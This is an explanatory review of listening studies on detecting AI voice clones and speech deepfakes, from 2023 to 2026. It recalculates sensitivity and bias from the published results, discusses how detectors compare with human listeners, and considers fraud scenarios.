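# Can listeners detect AI-cloned voices?

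## The 2023 test in English and Mandarin, and how detection is measured

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Voice clones are a type of speech deepfake, which is speech generated by a machine-learning model and realistic enough to pass for a human recording. Speech deepfakes can also use a generic AI voice that doesn't copy anyone in particular. People use synthetic voices in virtual assistants, dubbing and accessibility tools, and criminals use them for impersonation.

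Many voice clones are made with text-to-speech software, which turns written text into spoken audio. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual process, in which the software converts the text into a string of speech sounds, an acoustic model predicts what those sounds should be like, and a vocoder turns the prediction into a sound wave. A cloning system adds a numerical summary of the target's voice, which a separate model computes from a sample recording. Early systems needed many recordings of each new voice, but recent ones can work from a few seconds of audio.

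Someone who answers a call from a cloned voice has to judge whether the voice sounds synthetic, whether it sounds like the person the caller claims to be, and whether to do what the caller asks. Most listening experiments test only the first of these judgments. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies, and in eight of them participants heard a single clip and labelled it real or fake.

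A listener can make two kinds of error in that test: missing a fake or calling a real recording fake. The hit rate is the share of fake clips that listeners correctly call fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real clips that they wrongly call fake. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the balance between the two rates, and a hit rate alone may not reflect any ability to detect fakes. Someone who answers "fake" at random 73% of the time will correctly label 73% of the fake clips but wrongly label 73% of the real ones.

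Psychologists therefore combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The random answerer's two rates are equal, so d′ is 0. Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer, whatever the clip. It is usually measured by c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. When the fakes are the target, a negative c means a tendency to answer "fake".

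### What the listeners heard

In *Warning*, a University College London paper published in PLOS ONE, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people online, 281 in English and 248 in Mandarin. The real clips came from two public datasets, each containing recordings of one woman reading generic sentences. For the fakes, the researchers used publicly available text-to-speech models trained on each woman's recordings to generate the same sentences. They chose sentences that were not in the training data, since a model might reproduce a recording it was trained on too closely for the clip to represent its usual output.

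The synthesiser was VITS, which Kim, Kong and Son (2021) introduced in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech*. The English dataset holds about 24 hours of speech from one reader, so the fakes copied a real person, but from far more audio than a voicemail provides. The participants are unlikely to have known either woman's voice. VITS was good by the standards of 2021. Raters in Kim and colleagues' test gave its English speech 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.46 for the real recordings. But rating clips for naturalness is a different task from detecting fakes, and Mai's listeners still told real speech from fake more often than not.

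Each participant completed 20 trials. The study randomly assigned 260 people to judge single clips and 269 to judge pairs. In each pair, the real and the synthetic voice spoke the same sentence, and the listener had to pick the fake. All participants could replay the audio as often as they liked, and they rated their confidence and wrote down their reasons. They knew that some clips were fake but not what proportion, and they were not told whether their answers were right.

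The single-clip answers, with both languages together, came out like this:

| | Answered "real" | Answered "fake" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips | 1,761 | 837 | 2,598 |
| Fake clips | 681 | 1,841 | 2,522 |

The paper's best-known number, 73%, is the hit rate, the share of fake clips that listeners correctly called fake (1,841 of 2,522). Listeners judged 70.35% of all clips correctly, which is within the 60–80% range that Gohsen and colleagues found in a large proportion of the studies they reviewed. Later papers sometimes confuse the two figures. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), for instance, reports that listeners classified the recordings correctly on 73% of trials. The figures differ by less than three points, but the hit rate doesn't include the false alarm rate, which was 32% because listeners also called 837 of 2,598 real recordings fake.

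Mai and colleagues do not report d′, but it can be calculated from the table. The hit rate converts to a z-score of 0.61 and the false alarm rate to −0.46, so d′ is about 1.07. Listeners therefore did much better than guessing but were far from reliable. Pooling answers from people with different biases towards answering "real" or "fake" tends to lower d′ slightly.

Most of the false alarms come from listeners' difficulty in hearing the difference between real and fake clips. Mai and colleagues suspect that so many real clips were judged fake partly because the briefing had made people sceptical, but the same table casts some doubt on this. The value of c is only −0.08, a very slight leaning towards "fake", and a perfectly neutral listener with the same sensitivity would still have called about 30% of the real clips fake. The briefing did matter if people who expected no fakes would have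 leaned strongly towards "real", which is possible.

### Why a reference clip helps

With pairs, listeners picked the fake 85.6% of the time. Some of this gain comes from the format, because the listener has two clips to judge and knows that exactly one is fake. Standard signal detection theory predicts that someone with a d′ of 1.07 would get about 78% of pairs right for that reason alone. The remaining eight points or so plausibly come from hearing the same words twice. An odd pause that might otherwise be put down to the speaker's habit or the text stands out when the other clip has the same sentence without it.

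A person on the phone rarely has this help. A daughter may know her father's voice well and have hours of him on video, but she will not have a recording of him saying the sentence she has just heard. Mai and colleagues call their paired set-up unrealistic for this reason.

### Five examples and 3.84 points

Before the test, about half the participants went through familiarisation, in which they heard five clips labelled as synthetic, as often as they liked. The others spent the time listing possible uses of synthetic speech.

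Mai and colleagues measured the effect with a score that combines correctness and confidence. They mapped the ten-point confidence scale onto a range from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty). A listener who reported 88% confidence scored 0.88 if right and 0.12 if wrong. On this scale, familiarisation added 3.84 points on average (p = 0.001), and the gain was almost the same for single clips and pairs.

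The effect is small but statistically solid, and it may be smaller than it looks. A listener who gets 70% of clips right can gain four points on this score by becoming ten points more confident, without changing any answer. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a better check because raising everyone's confidence evenly doesn't change it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake receives a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. For single clips, the AUROC was 73.83% without familiarisation and 75.54% with it.

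The confidence-weighted score has also caused confusion. Mai and colleagues calculate that familiarisation brings single-clip listeners to 52.31% for a clip of average length, and describe this as an accuracy slightly above chance. But the figure is a weighted score calculated for the English group, and is a poor guide to how often people were right. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes detection accuracy in the experiment as approaching chance levels, possibly because of this figure. The figure is oddly low even for a weighted score, since someone who was right 70% of the time and always reported 75% confidence would score 60%. Mai and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

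### What made no difference

Mandarin listeners scored 1.79 points higher than English listeners, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.202). The uncertainty range, from about one point in favour of English to four and a half in favour of Mandarin, is decent evidence against a large gap. The result is weaker evidence about the languages themselves, because each had only one speaker and one trained model. An unusually good Mandarin model could have hidden a real advantage for Mandarin listeners. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), American and Chinese participants were also close together on audio, at 50.6% and 51.7% accuracy, but German participants reached 59.2%. The similarity between English and Mandarin may therefore not extend to every language, or to every language's synthesisers.

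Replaying a clip was not associated with better answers (correlation −0.05), and people who took longer over the whole task did barely better (0.10). These results don't quite show that a second listen is useless, because listeners chose when to replay and may have done so mostly for clips they found hard. People did no better on question 20 than on question 1, and this flat performance across the session is easier to interpret. Longer clips helped a little when people heard them in pairs, by a bit over a point per second, but length had no reliable effect when people heard one clip at a time.

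The reasons participants wrote for their answers are perhaps the most discouraging part of the study. People who correctly accepted a real English clip mentioned its pauses, tone and intonation, and so did people who wrongly rejected one. The same overlap appeared in Mandarin, although English listeners wrote more about breathing, while Mandarin listeners wrote more about cadence, fluency and the pacing between words. Participants were attending to features that do sometimes differ between human and synthetic speech, but they could not tell whether a given pause indicated a real or a synthetic voice, and advice to "listen for unnatural pauses" would have given them no new information.

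### Individuals, crowds and detectors

On clips of a familiar type, single listeners performed worst, with an AUROC of 74–76%. When Mai and colleagues averaged all the scores for each clip, the AUROC rose to 95.51% without familiarisation and 94.04% with it, so the small benefit of the five examples disappeared. Averaging works because people make different mistakes. One listener may distrust a breath and another a flat vowel, but over enough people these errors cancel and leave whatever signal the listeners share.

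Judging by the numbers of participants and clips, each crowd average drew on only one to three dozen people. Mai and colleagues recommend crowd-sourcing as a stopgap, for example within fact-checking services. That seems sensible for a suspicious recording of a politician, but it can't help someone who is alone on a call.

The researchers also ran automated detectors, programs trained to classify a clip as real or synthetic, on the same material. Detectors trained on the same two speakers and on VITS fakes separated the clips perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. Detectors trained on other datasets scored 25.31%. A score below 50% means that they tended to rate real recordings as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. Reversing all their outputs would have matched the performance of the average human listener, but a user cannot know in advance that a detector needs reversing.

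Mai and colleagues take this as a sign that people cope better with unfamiliar conditions. The comparison is fair in that the listeners had no training on these voices either, but it rests on one older detector design and one synthesiser. In *VoiceWukong*, a later benchmark of 12 detectors, the best had an equal error rate of 13.5%, meaning that it missed 13.5% of fakes when set to wrongly flag the same share of real clips. All the others exceeded 20%. Those are poor results for a security tool, though much better than ranking real and fake clips in the wrong order.

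### Is training people unrealistic?

Mai and colleagues conclude that "attempting to improve human detection capabilities is unrealistic", but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The treatment was five fake clips, with no labelled real clips for contrast, and participants weren't told during the test which answers were wrong. It would have been surprising if they had learned much. Players of the Fraunhofer listening game, an online contest against a detector, did improve when they had feedback.

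More exposure without feedback does not seem to improve detection, however. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 native Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", using a newer synthesiser. After training, d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.34 for the better clones and from 0.51 to 0.76 for a cruder version, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The listeners' response bias did shift markedly. One explanation the researchers offer is that people noticed that two-thirds of the training material was AI speech and became readier to give that answer. Someone who looked only at the hit rate could mistake such a shift for learning. Recordings of brain activity did begin to distinguish the types of speech after the session, which suggests that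 listeners' brains register differences they have not yet learned to use.

Teaching specific cues has worked slightly better. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which undergraduates took a short module on features such as pitch, pauses, audible breaths and the small bursts of air in consonants. Afterwards they improved modestly, giving fewer "unsure" answers and correctly classifying more of the clips that had puzzled them at first. Together, these studies are good evidence that playing people a few examples gives them almost no protection. The 2023 experiment did not test longer practice with feedback and current clones.

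Two other features of the design probably made the listeners seem better at detecting clones than they would be in ordinary life. One is the age of the synthesiser, which Mai and colleagues acknowledge. Sun and colleagues report accuracy of only about 60% for clones from a commercial system, and the d′ values in Yang's experiment are mostly less than half of 1.07.

The other is forewarning. Mai's participants knew that their job was to catch fakes, and the evidence is mixed on whether unsuspecting people would do worse. Sun and colleagues cite work in which prior information about possible exposure affected recognition. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the suspicious stretches of each recording. They found no main effect of how they framed the instructions, and their listeners detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels. Gohsen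 and colleagues tested distraction by giving 30 people a light memory task while they judged cloned newsreaders, and accuracy did not generally fall. All of these participants knew they were in an experiment about fake speech, unlike someone who answers the phone while cooking.

### When fakes are rare

About half of the clips in the experiment were fake. The proportion is far lower on a real telephone line, so a call that someone judges fake is much less likely to be a clone. If 100 of every 100,000 calls were clones and people made errors at the same rates as in the 2023 test, they would flag 73 of the clones and miss 27. They would also flag about 32% of the 99,900 genuine calls, or roughly 32,200. Only about one in 440 flagged calls would be a clone.

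Nobody could live like that, so in practice people lean heavily towards "real". This bias lets ordinary calls go ahead but lowers the hit rate. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) consider the same mix of calls with a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs only 1% of legitimate calls. That defence would stop 90 attacks and interrupt 999 legitimate calls. The standard model predicts that a listener with a d′ of 1.07 would catch about 11 of the 100 clones at the same 1% false alarm rate.

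## The Fraunhofer listening game: people and detectors in 2021 and 2026

Players of an online game from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for computer security, learn after every clip whether they were right, unlike listeners in the 2023 experiment, who were never told. The institute has run two studies with the game, the first in 2021 and the second in 2025 and 2026 with much newer synthesisers. The studies are useful evidence on whether feedback helps and whether fakes have become harder to detect.

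### How a round works

Players in the newer study first gave their age, rated their IT skill from 1 to 5 and said whether English was their native language. In the game, players hear one clip, which they can repeat, and mark it as real or fake. The screen then shows the correct answer and an automated detector's verdict on the same clip. The game has no set number of rounds and, according to its start page, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Can you spot the audio Deepfake?*, "will not stop on its own".

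By design, half the clips are real. For a fake, the software first picks a synthesis method and then a random clip made with it. Methods that fool people come up more often, according to this weight:

w = 1 − a / (1 + ε)

Here a is the share of the method's earlier fakes that players caught. The small constant ε, set at 0.03 in the first study, keeps a method in the game even if players always catch it. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, the first report on the game, Müller, Markert and Böttinger (2021) explain that many of the available fakes were poor and that playing them repeatedly would have yielded little information. Players caught one method's fakes more than 95% of the time.

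The rule makes the game's overall hit rate much lower than it would be if every method came up equally often. A method that players catch 95% of the time gets a weight of 0.08, and one that they catch half the time gets 0.51. If these were the only two methods, the average hit rate would be 72.5% with equal play and about 56% with the weights.

### The 2021 players and the silence shortcut

The first report covered 200 players. The final version, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022, covered 472 players and 14,912 rounds. The clips came from ASVspoof 2019, a public dataset for training and testing detectors, and the fakes were made with 13 synthesis methods.

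Accuracy declined with age, and native English speakers did slightly better than other players. IT skill made no difference. The age effect might reflect hearing loss at high frequencies or less exposure to digital media, but the game's results don't show which. The players were also an unusual group, since 158 of the first 200 were in Germany and only 24 rated their IT skill below 3 out of 5.

In the first report, the detector beat the players on 12 of the 13 methods. In the final version, it was right about 95% of the time when it could use the silence in the recordings, but without that shortcut it did about as well as the players and struggled with the same methods.

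The shortcut existed because real recordings in ASVspoof 2019 tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end. Developers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train text-to-speech software, so its output starts and stops more abruptly. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network on only the length of each clip's opening silence, and it reached up to 85% accuracy.

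They also tested more serious detectors with and without the silence. One had the same basic design as the game's first detector, and its equal error rate rose from about 7% to 35% when they trimmed the test clips. The rate for RawNet2, a standard detector of the time, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when they trimmed both the training and test clips. The difference in the length of the silence is an accident of how people assembled the dataset, and a scammer could remove it by adding a pause. Silence can still be a legitimate clue, because real background noise is hard to imitate.

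### The 2026 repeat

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated the study with the same interface and sampling rule, but replaced the clips with fakes from 138 systems and real speech from three other collections. The papers do not report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from the published rates.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
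| Synthesis systems | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes called fake (hit rate) | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips accepted as real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| All clips judged correctly | 72.8% | 68.7% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Detector accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The hit rate varied widely by type of synthesiser. Players caught 85.9% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5, a newer edition of the detector benchmark, and about 75% of those from an older type of text-to-speech system. They caught 65.9% of those from systems that build speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds text. Fakes from commercial services such as ElevenLabs, Resemble AI and Cartesia were the hardest to catch, at 61.3%. With the overall false alarm rate of 35.9%, that gives a d′ of about 0.65 for commercial voices, a little over half the 2021 value. This is probably the more relevant number for anyone worried about fraud, because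 commercial services are easy to use.

Age and native language no longer made a noticeable difference. But the age comparison covers only players from 18 to 49, so it is little evidence about older people, who appeared more vulnerable in the 2021 results. Players who gave themselves the top IT rating did about four points better than the rest.

### Have people become more distrustful?

Müller and Choong call their main result a "skepticism shift". The hit rate barely changed while listeners rejected many more real clips, so the researchers conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have come to distrust real speech. Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)*, presents the two rounds of the game as a direct comparison across four years.

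The conclusion doesn't follow from the two rates. If players had kept their 2021 sensitivity (d′ = 1.21) and only become readier to answer "fake", they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real clips. At the 2026 false alarm rate, their hit rate would have risen to about 80%. It fell slightly instead, because players had become worse at telling real clips from fakes.

Players also became somewhat more inclined to answer "fake". If sensitivity had fallen to 0.92 with no change in bias, they would have judged about 68% of both real and fake clips correctly. On this calculation, roughly five of the 8.6 points lost on real clips come from poorer discrimination and the rest from the shift towards "fake". The resulting bias is small and very close to the −0.08 in the 2023 experiment.

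Even that small shift may have come from the game. According to the paper, each clip had an even chance of being real, but accuracy of 64.1% on real clips and 71.2% on fakes can average 68.7% only if about 65% of the judged clips were fake. The separate figures for newer and older synthesisers give almost the same proportion. Players saw the correct answer after every round, so they could have noticed that most clips were fake and adjusted. Yang and colleagues saw a similar shift after training in which two-thirds of the material was AI speech. The 2021 rates for real and fake clips are too close together to show what the mix was then.

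The real clips also came from different sources, which complicates the comparison. The 2021 game used ASVspoof 2019, while the 2026 game used ASVspoof 5, In-The-Wild, and LJSpeech, a corpus of one woman reading aloud. A flat reading style or a poor recording could make a genuine clip sound synthetic, however trusting the listener is. Playing the 2021 clips to new players would help separate a change in listeners from a change in recordings.

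The players differed as well. The first report included only people who had played at least ten rounds, while the 2026 study required only five. The average fell from about 32 rounds per player to 20, so a larger share of the 2026 answers came from beginners, who do worse. Players in both studies chose to take part, and those who sought out a deepfake game in 2026 may have been unusually suspicious or unusually confident. Some may also have played in 2021, but the researchers could not check this.

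Growing distrust of real recordings would still matter, because a court or newsroom could lose good evidence that people assume is fake. Müller and Choong sensibly argue that public campaigns should warn against excessive suspicion as well as deception. But the game is weak evidence that such distrust has spread, because players expect fakes and face no consequences for rejecting a real voice. Müller and Choong themselves cite a 2025 study by San Segundo and colleagues in which listeners generally leaned towards "real".

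### What feedback teaches

Mai's listeners barely improved without feedback. In the 2021 game, people who played at least 20 rounds went from 67% accuracy in their first ten to 80% afterwards, and then stopped improving. A change in bias could not easily produce this 13-point gain, which for an unbiased listener would mean that d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.7. The 80% is well above the 72.8% average for all players, perhaps partly because people who were good at the game played longer.

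The gain in 2026 was much smaller. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20 rounds. The two figures cover different sets of players because people dropped out along the way, and only 136 of the 1,768 reached round 50.

Some or all of the four points could also come from listeners learning that most clips were fake. With 65% fakes, a listener with a d′ of 0.92 would be right about 68% of the time with no bias, and about 71% of the time with a strong bias towards answering "fake". The researchers have released every answer with its round number, so anyone could check whether d′ rose with practice.

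One plausible reason for the smaller gain is the larger number of synthesisers. With 13 methods, a player could hear the same one several times and learn its quirks, but with 138, most fakes in a short session come from a system the player hasn't heard before. A person receiving a scam call is closer to the second situation, because they won't have practised on the caller's software.

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of videos with sound, found a similarly modest benefit. In the study, 110 people judged 40 videos from each of two datasets, then judged the same videos again with corrective feedback. Accuracy on one dataset rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, though participants may have remembered some of the answers. Their confidence also exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points, which could be harmful if it led someone to trust their ear instead of calling back on a known number.

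### How far ahead are the detectors?

Müller and Choong report that their detector remained stable, at 95.5% in 2021 and 94.5% in 2026, and that it beat people by more than 20 points both times. The 2021 figure is a poor baseline because that detector could use the silence shortcut. Without the shortcut, its advantage over people largely disappeared.

The second figure comes from a different, newer detector, which the researchers trained on a mix of public and internal data. Outsiders cannot tell how closely that data resembled the clips in the game. Most of the fakes came from ASVspoof 5 and a collection called MLAAD, while two of the three sources of real speech contributed no fakes. A detector could therefore gain accuracy by recognising which collection a clip came from instead of signs of synthesis, much as earlier detectors recognised silence, and the paper does not test for this.

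The detector's accuracy also varied by type of synthesiser, exceeding 99% on four of the ten families but falling to 83.7% on the systems that build speech piece by piece. Müller and Choong acknowledge that detectors often do badly on systems missing from their training data.

Müller, the first author, has worked part-time since November 2024 as a consultant on deepfake detection for Resemble AI, which makes synthetic voices, including some of those in the game. The company also sells protection against them, and SiliconANGLE's *Resemble AI hauls in $13M for its different approach to deepfake detection* (2025) reported the launch of a new detection model in December 2025. A finding that people are unreliable and detectors work well suits such a business. The paper lists the affiliation, and others can recalculate the human results from the public data, but an independent test of the detector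 would be more convincing.

*Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, a 2024 study by Warren, Tucker and colleagues, found that people and machines made different kinds of mistake. The researchers tested 1,212 native English speakers in the United States on three public datasets. They gave no feedback and avoided the word "deepfake", asking only whether each voice was human or computer-generated. Listeners were about 73% accurate but leaned towards answering "human", the opposite of the 2026 players. Some trusted a clip because they heard breathing, or because they believed that computers couldn't produce a convincing accent.

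Warren and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three listeners on each clip with the average result of four detectors. On 3,400 clips from ASVspoof 2021, half of them fake, people were 76% accurate and the detectors 78%. People missed more of the fakes (33% versus 16%), while the detectors wrongly flagged more of the real clips (28% versus 15%). These detectors are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

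Because of these differences, combining listeners and detectors might improve detection. Flagging a clip when either the listeners or the detectors classified it as fake would have caught 94% of the fakes, but also flagged 37% of the real recordings. Flagging a clip only when both classified it as fake would have cut false alarms to 6%, but caught only 57% of the fakes. Both rules give a d′ between 1.7 and 1.9, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 for people or detectors alone. That is a useful improvement, but a bank would still have to choose between turning away many genuine customers and letting many fakes through.

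## Clones made with commercial tools, and voices the listener knows

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A magician had made the clone for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Research software produced most of the fakes in the earlier experiments, so those results may not carry over to clones made with commercial tools.

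*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested ElevenLabs clones of 220 Americans. The speakers recorded responses to 32 prompts, some by reading sentences aloud and others by talking freely. The researchers cloned each voice from only the person's first two recordings, then had the clone speak transcripts of the person's responses. Listeners heard clips that averaged about five seconds. The paper's 2024 preprint discloses that ElevenLabs provided access to its service and that Farid co-founded a company that develops detection techniques. However, the recordings and the listeners' answers are public.

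### Sounding like someone and sounding human

In the first of two experiments, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. For the pairs with two different people, the researchers picked voices that a speaker-recognition model rated as similar.

| Pair | Median share of "same person" answers |
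|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Real clips of two different people | 11% |
| A real clip and a clone of a different person | 4% |

The typical listener therefore accepted a clone as the original speaker about five times in six, which the paper rounds to 80%. Listeners seldom answered "same" for two different people, so they were not simply giving that answer every time. The clones were still less convincing than real clips, since 59% of listeners accepted every pair of real clips from one person but only 27% accepted every pair of a person and their clone.

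In the second experiment, on naturalness, another 300 people heard two real and two AI-generated examples, then labelled clips one at a time as real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real clips, and about a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.73, compared with 1.07 in the 2023 test. The 60.8% is almost the same as the 61.3% for commercial voices in the 2026 Fraunhofer game. The 60% figure that Sun and colleagues report for a commercial system comes from this experiment, so it is not separate evidence.

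The 80% and the 60% measure different things. Listeners judge naturalness by comparing a clip with their general idea of how people sound, and identity by comparing it with a particular voice they heard a few seconds earlier. A generic AI voice can therefore sound human without resembling anyone the listener knows, and a listener can recognise their brother in a clone that has an odd rhythm.

Listeners who answered "same person" to a clone were also not exactly mistaken, because the clone does copy that person's voice and nobody had asked them whether the recording was genuine. The 80% figure measures how well the software copies voices, not how many people would fall for a scam. The remaining answers don't show that listeners detected the clones, since a listener can hear two different people without suspecting a machine. Someone who picks up the phone and hears a relative's voice probably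 decides who is speaking first, and may never consider whether the voice is genuine.

### Longer and less scripted speech

Listeners in the naturalness task did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so Barrington and colleagues ran a small follow-up to separate the two effects. They played 30 new people 25 clips that included longer scripted passages and shorter unscripted ones. Median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted speech, 76.7% for unscripted speech and 83.3% for clips that combined the two, such as a speaker reading out a question and then answering it. But length and spontaneity were still correlated in the new set, and neither had a statistically significant effect when the researchers analysed them together.

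They suggest that people could expose a fraudulent voice by keeping the caller talking and asking open-ended questions. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because the listeners heard recordings and couldn't ask questions. Part of the advantage may also come from recognising real speech as real, rather than from catching clones. Only six clips in the main naturalness task got a correct answer from everyone who heard them. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um".

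A small Spanish experiment gives better evidence that spontaneous speech exposes clones. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) asked 28 native Spanish speakers to judge ElevenLabs clones of audiobook readers and of celebrities giving interviews. The listeners caught 71.1% of the Spanish interview clones but only 51.4% of the audiobook clones. They also accepted more of the real interviews as real than of the real audiobooks. The interviews always came second, but practice is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because the listeners got no feedback and Mai's listeners did not improve over a session without it.

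The advantage disappeared when the clones spoke Japanese, which almost none of the participants knew. They detected 48.9% of the interview clones and 53.6% of the audiobook clones. Listeners may need to know a language well to notice when its casual rhythms are wrong, although the software may also handle the two languages differently.

Text-to-speech software generated all of these clones from a transcript. A scammer could instead use voice conversion, which Sun and colleagues describe as changing one person's recorded speech into another person's voice. The scammer's own hesitations and timing might remain in the output, which could make open-ended questions less useful.

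Barrington's participants also described what they had listened for. They mentioned background noise 79 times across the two experiments, but the amount of noise in a clip had no significant effect on performance. In the naturalness task, the most accurate fifth of listeners relied mainly on inflection and mentioned the pace of speech more often than the least accurate fifth did. The least accurate fifth cited breathing as often as inflection, and breathing may mislead people because current software can reproduce it. These are self-reports, though, and telling less accurate listeners to pay attention to pace might not improve their accuracy.

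### Clones that listeners could not tell from people

Barrington's listeners beat chance, but Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that listeners could barely tell ElevenLabs clones from real speech. They used recordings of 40 people, clones of the same people made from about four minutes of audio each, and 40 generic AI voices, also from ElevenLabs, that matched the real speakers in gender and accent.

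Each voice spoke a single sentence. A different group of 50 people living in the UK took part in each of three experiments, which combined the voices in different ways:

| Voices in the experiment | Real voices called human | Clones called human | Generic voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

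In the first experiment, d′ was 1.30, so people could tell the generic voices from the real ones fairly well. For the clones, it was 0.10 in the second experiment, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.13 in the third. The paper gives a d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices in the third experiment, but the response rates of 72% and 39% imply a value closer to 0.9.

The word "hyperrealistic" in the title refers to the finding that people sometimes judge AI-generated faces to be real more often than they do photographs of actual people. Lavan and colleagues found no such effect for voices on average, although some clones sounded more real than the people they copied.

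In the first two experiments, participants also rated how trustworthy each voice sounded before they learned that some were synthetic. They gave the generic voices 57.9 out of 100 and the real ones 53.8, even though they later identified 59% of the generic voices as AI.

### Why the same people sounded less human

All three experiments used the same real recordings. Listeners called 81% of them human when the other voices were generic, 62% when the others were clones, and 72% when both kinds were present. Listeners also called more of the clones human when the less convincing generic voices were included (70%) than when they were not (58%).

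A likely reason is that people judge each clip against the others they have heard. Real speakers sound more natural than generic AI voices, so listeners can separate the two groups. There is no obvious gap between real speakers and clones, but listeners who know that some of the voices are fake still have to draw a boundary somewhere, so they judge many real voices to be fake.

This makes it hard to interpret the acceptance rate for real speech in any single experiment. It also gives another possible explanation for why players of the Fraunhofer game rejected more real clips in 2026 than in 2021. Better fakes in the game could have had that effect even if the players were no more suspicious of voices in daily life.

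The way Lavan prepared the clips probably made the task harder too. The researchers removed background noise, breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and the synthetic recordings, and regenerated clips with obvious faults. They wanted to compare ideal examples of each kind, and someone preparing a fake voicemail could also discard bad attempts. But people hesitate on real calls, and the six clips that Barrington's listeners always classified correctly contained hesitations and mouth clicks. So the d′ of 0.10 is good evidence that a short, clean synthetic sentence can be indistinguishable from real speech, but weaker evidence about a conversation.

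### How much depends on the software and the task

ElevenLabs is not representative of all cloning software. In *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (2025), by Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, people rated human speech and clones from three systems for naturalness and similarity. The ElevenLabs clones were rated comparably to human speech. In the studies that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, the choice of synthesis method changed average accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

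In their own experiment, Gohsen and colleagues used TorToise, an open-source system, to clone four American and British newsreaders from at least an hour of speech each. Their 30 participants correctly labelled 63% of the clones and 70% of the real clips. Accuracy was 68% when they only listened and 66% when they also had to watch for a sequence of digits on a screen. Only 11 of the 30 found listening alone easier, so the second task was probably too easy to represent a real distraction. The same people were 75% accurate when the audio accompanied news footage that didn't show the speaker, but this part came last and had only eight clips per person.

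How listeners give their answers can matter even more than the software. Erscoi and Kinnunen asked 47 participants to mark suspicious stretches instead of labelling whole clips, then scored the marks in windows of a fifth of a second. Someone who correctly suspected a clip but marked only one strange word would have received almost no credit. Participants marked 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech and 3.6% of the authentic speech.

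Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the first figure as below chance, but chance is 50% only when people must choose between two answers. The participants had noticed a difference between the synthetic and authentic clips. When their marks were combined, all five fully synthetic clips came out as "partially synthetic" and four of the five authentic clips came out as authentic. The participants also rated the synthetic clips as more mechanical.

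Calculating d′ from the published rates makes the results more comparable. The d′ value for Lavan's clones comes directly from the paper.

| Fakes | Fakes caught | Real speech accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 Americans, ElevenLabs | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 |
| 40 speakers, ElevenLabs, cleaned audio | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Spanish audiobook readers, ElevenLabs | 51.4% | 62.6% | 0.36 |
| Spanish celebrity interviews, ElevenLabs | 71.1% | 77.5% | 1.31 |
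| Four newsreaders, TorToise | 63% | 70% | 0.86 |
| Several systems, marking task | 8.3% | 96.4% | 0.41 |

The last row covers fractions of a second instead of whole clips, so it is only roughly comparable. Still, sensitivity in the marking task was a little over half that of Barrington's listeners, a much smaller gap than the one between 8.3% and 60.8%. The first four rows all involve ElevenLabs software, yet d′ ranges from 0.10 to 1.31, so a single accuracy figure for "ElevenLabs clones" would mean little without a description of the speech and how the researchers prepared it.

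### Does it help to know the speaker?

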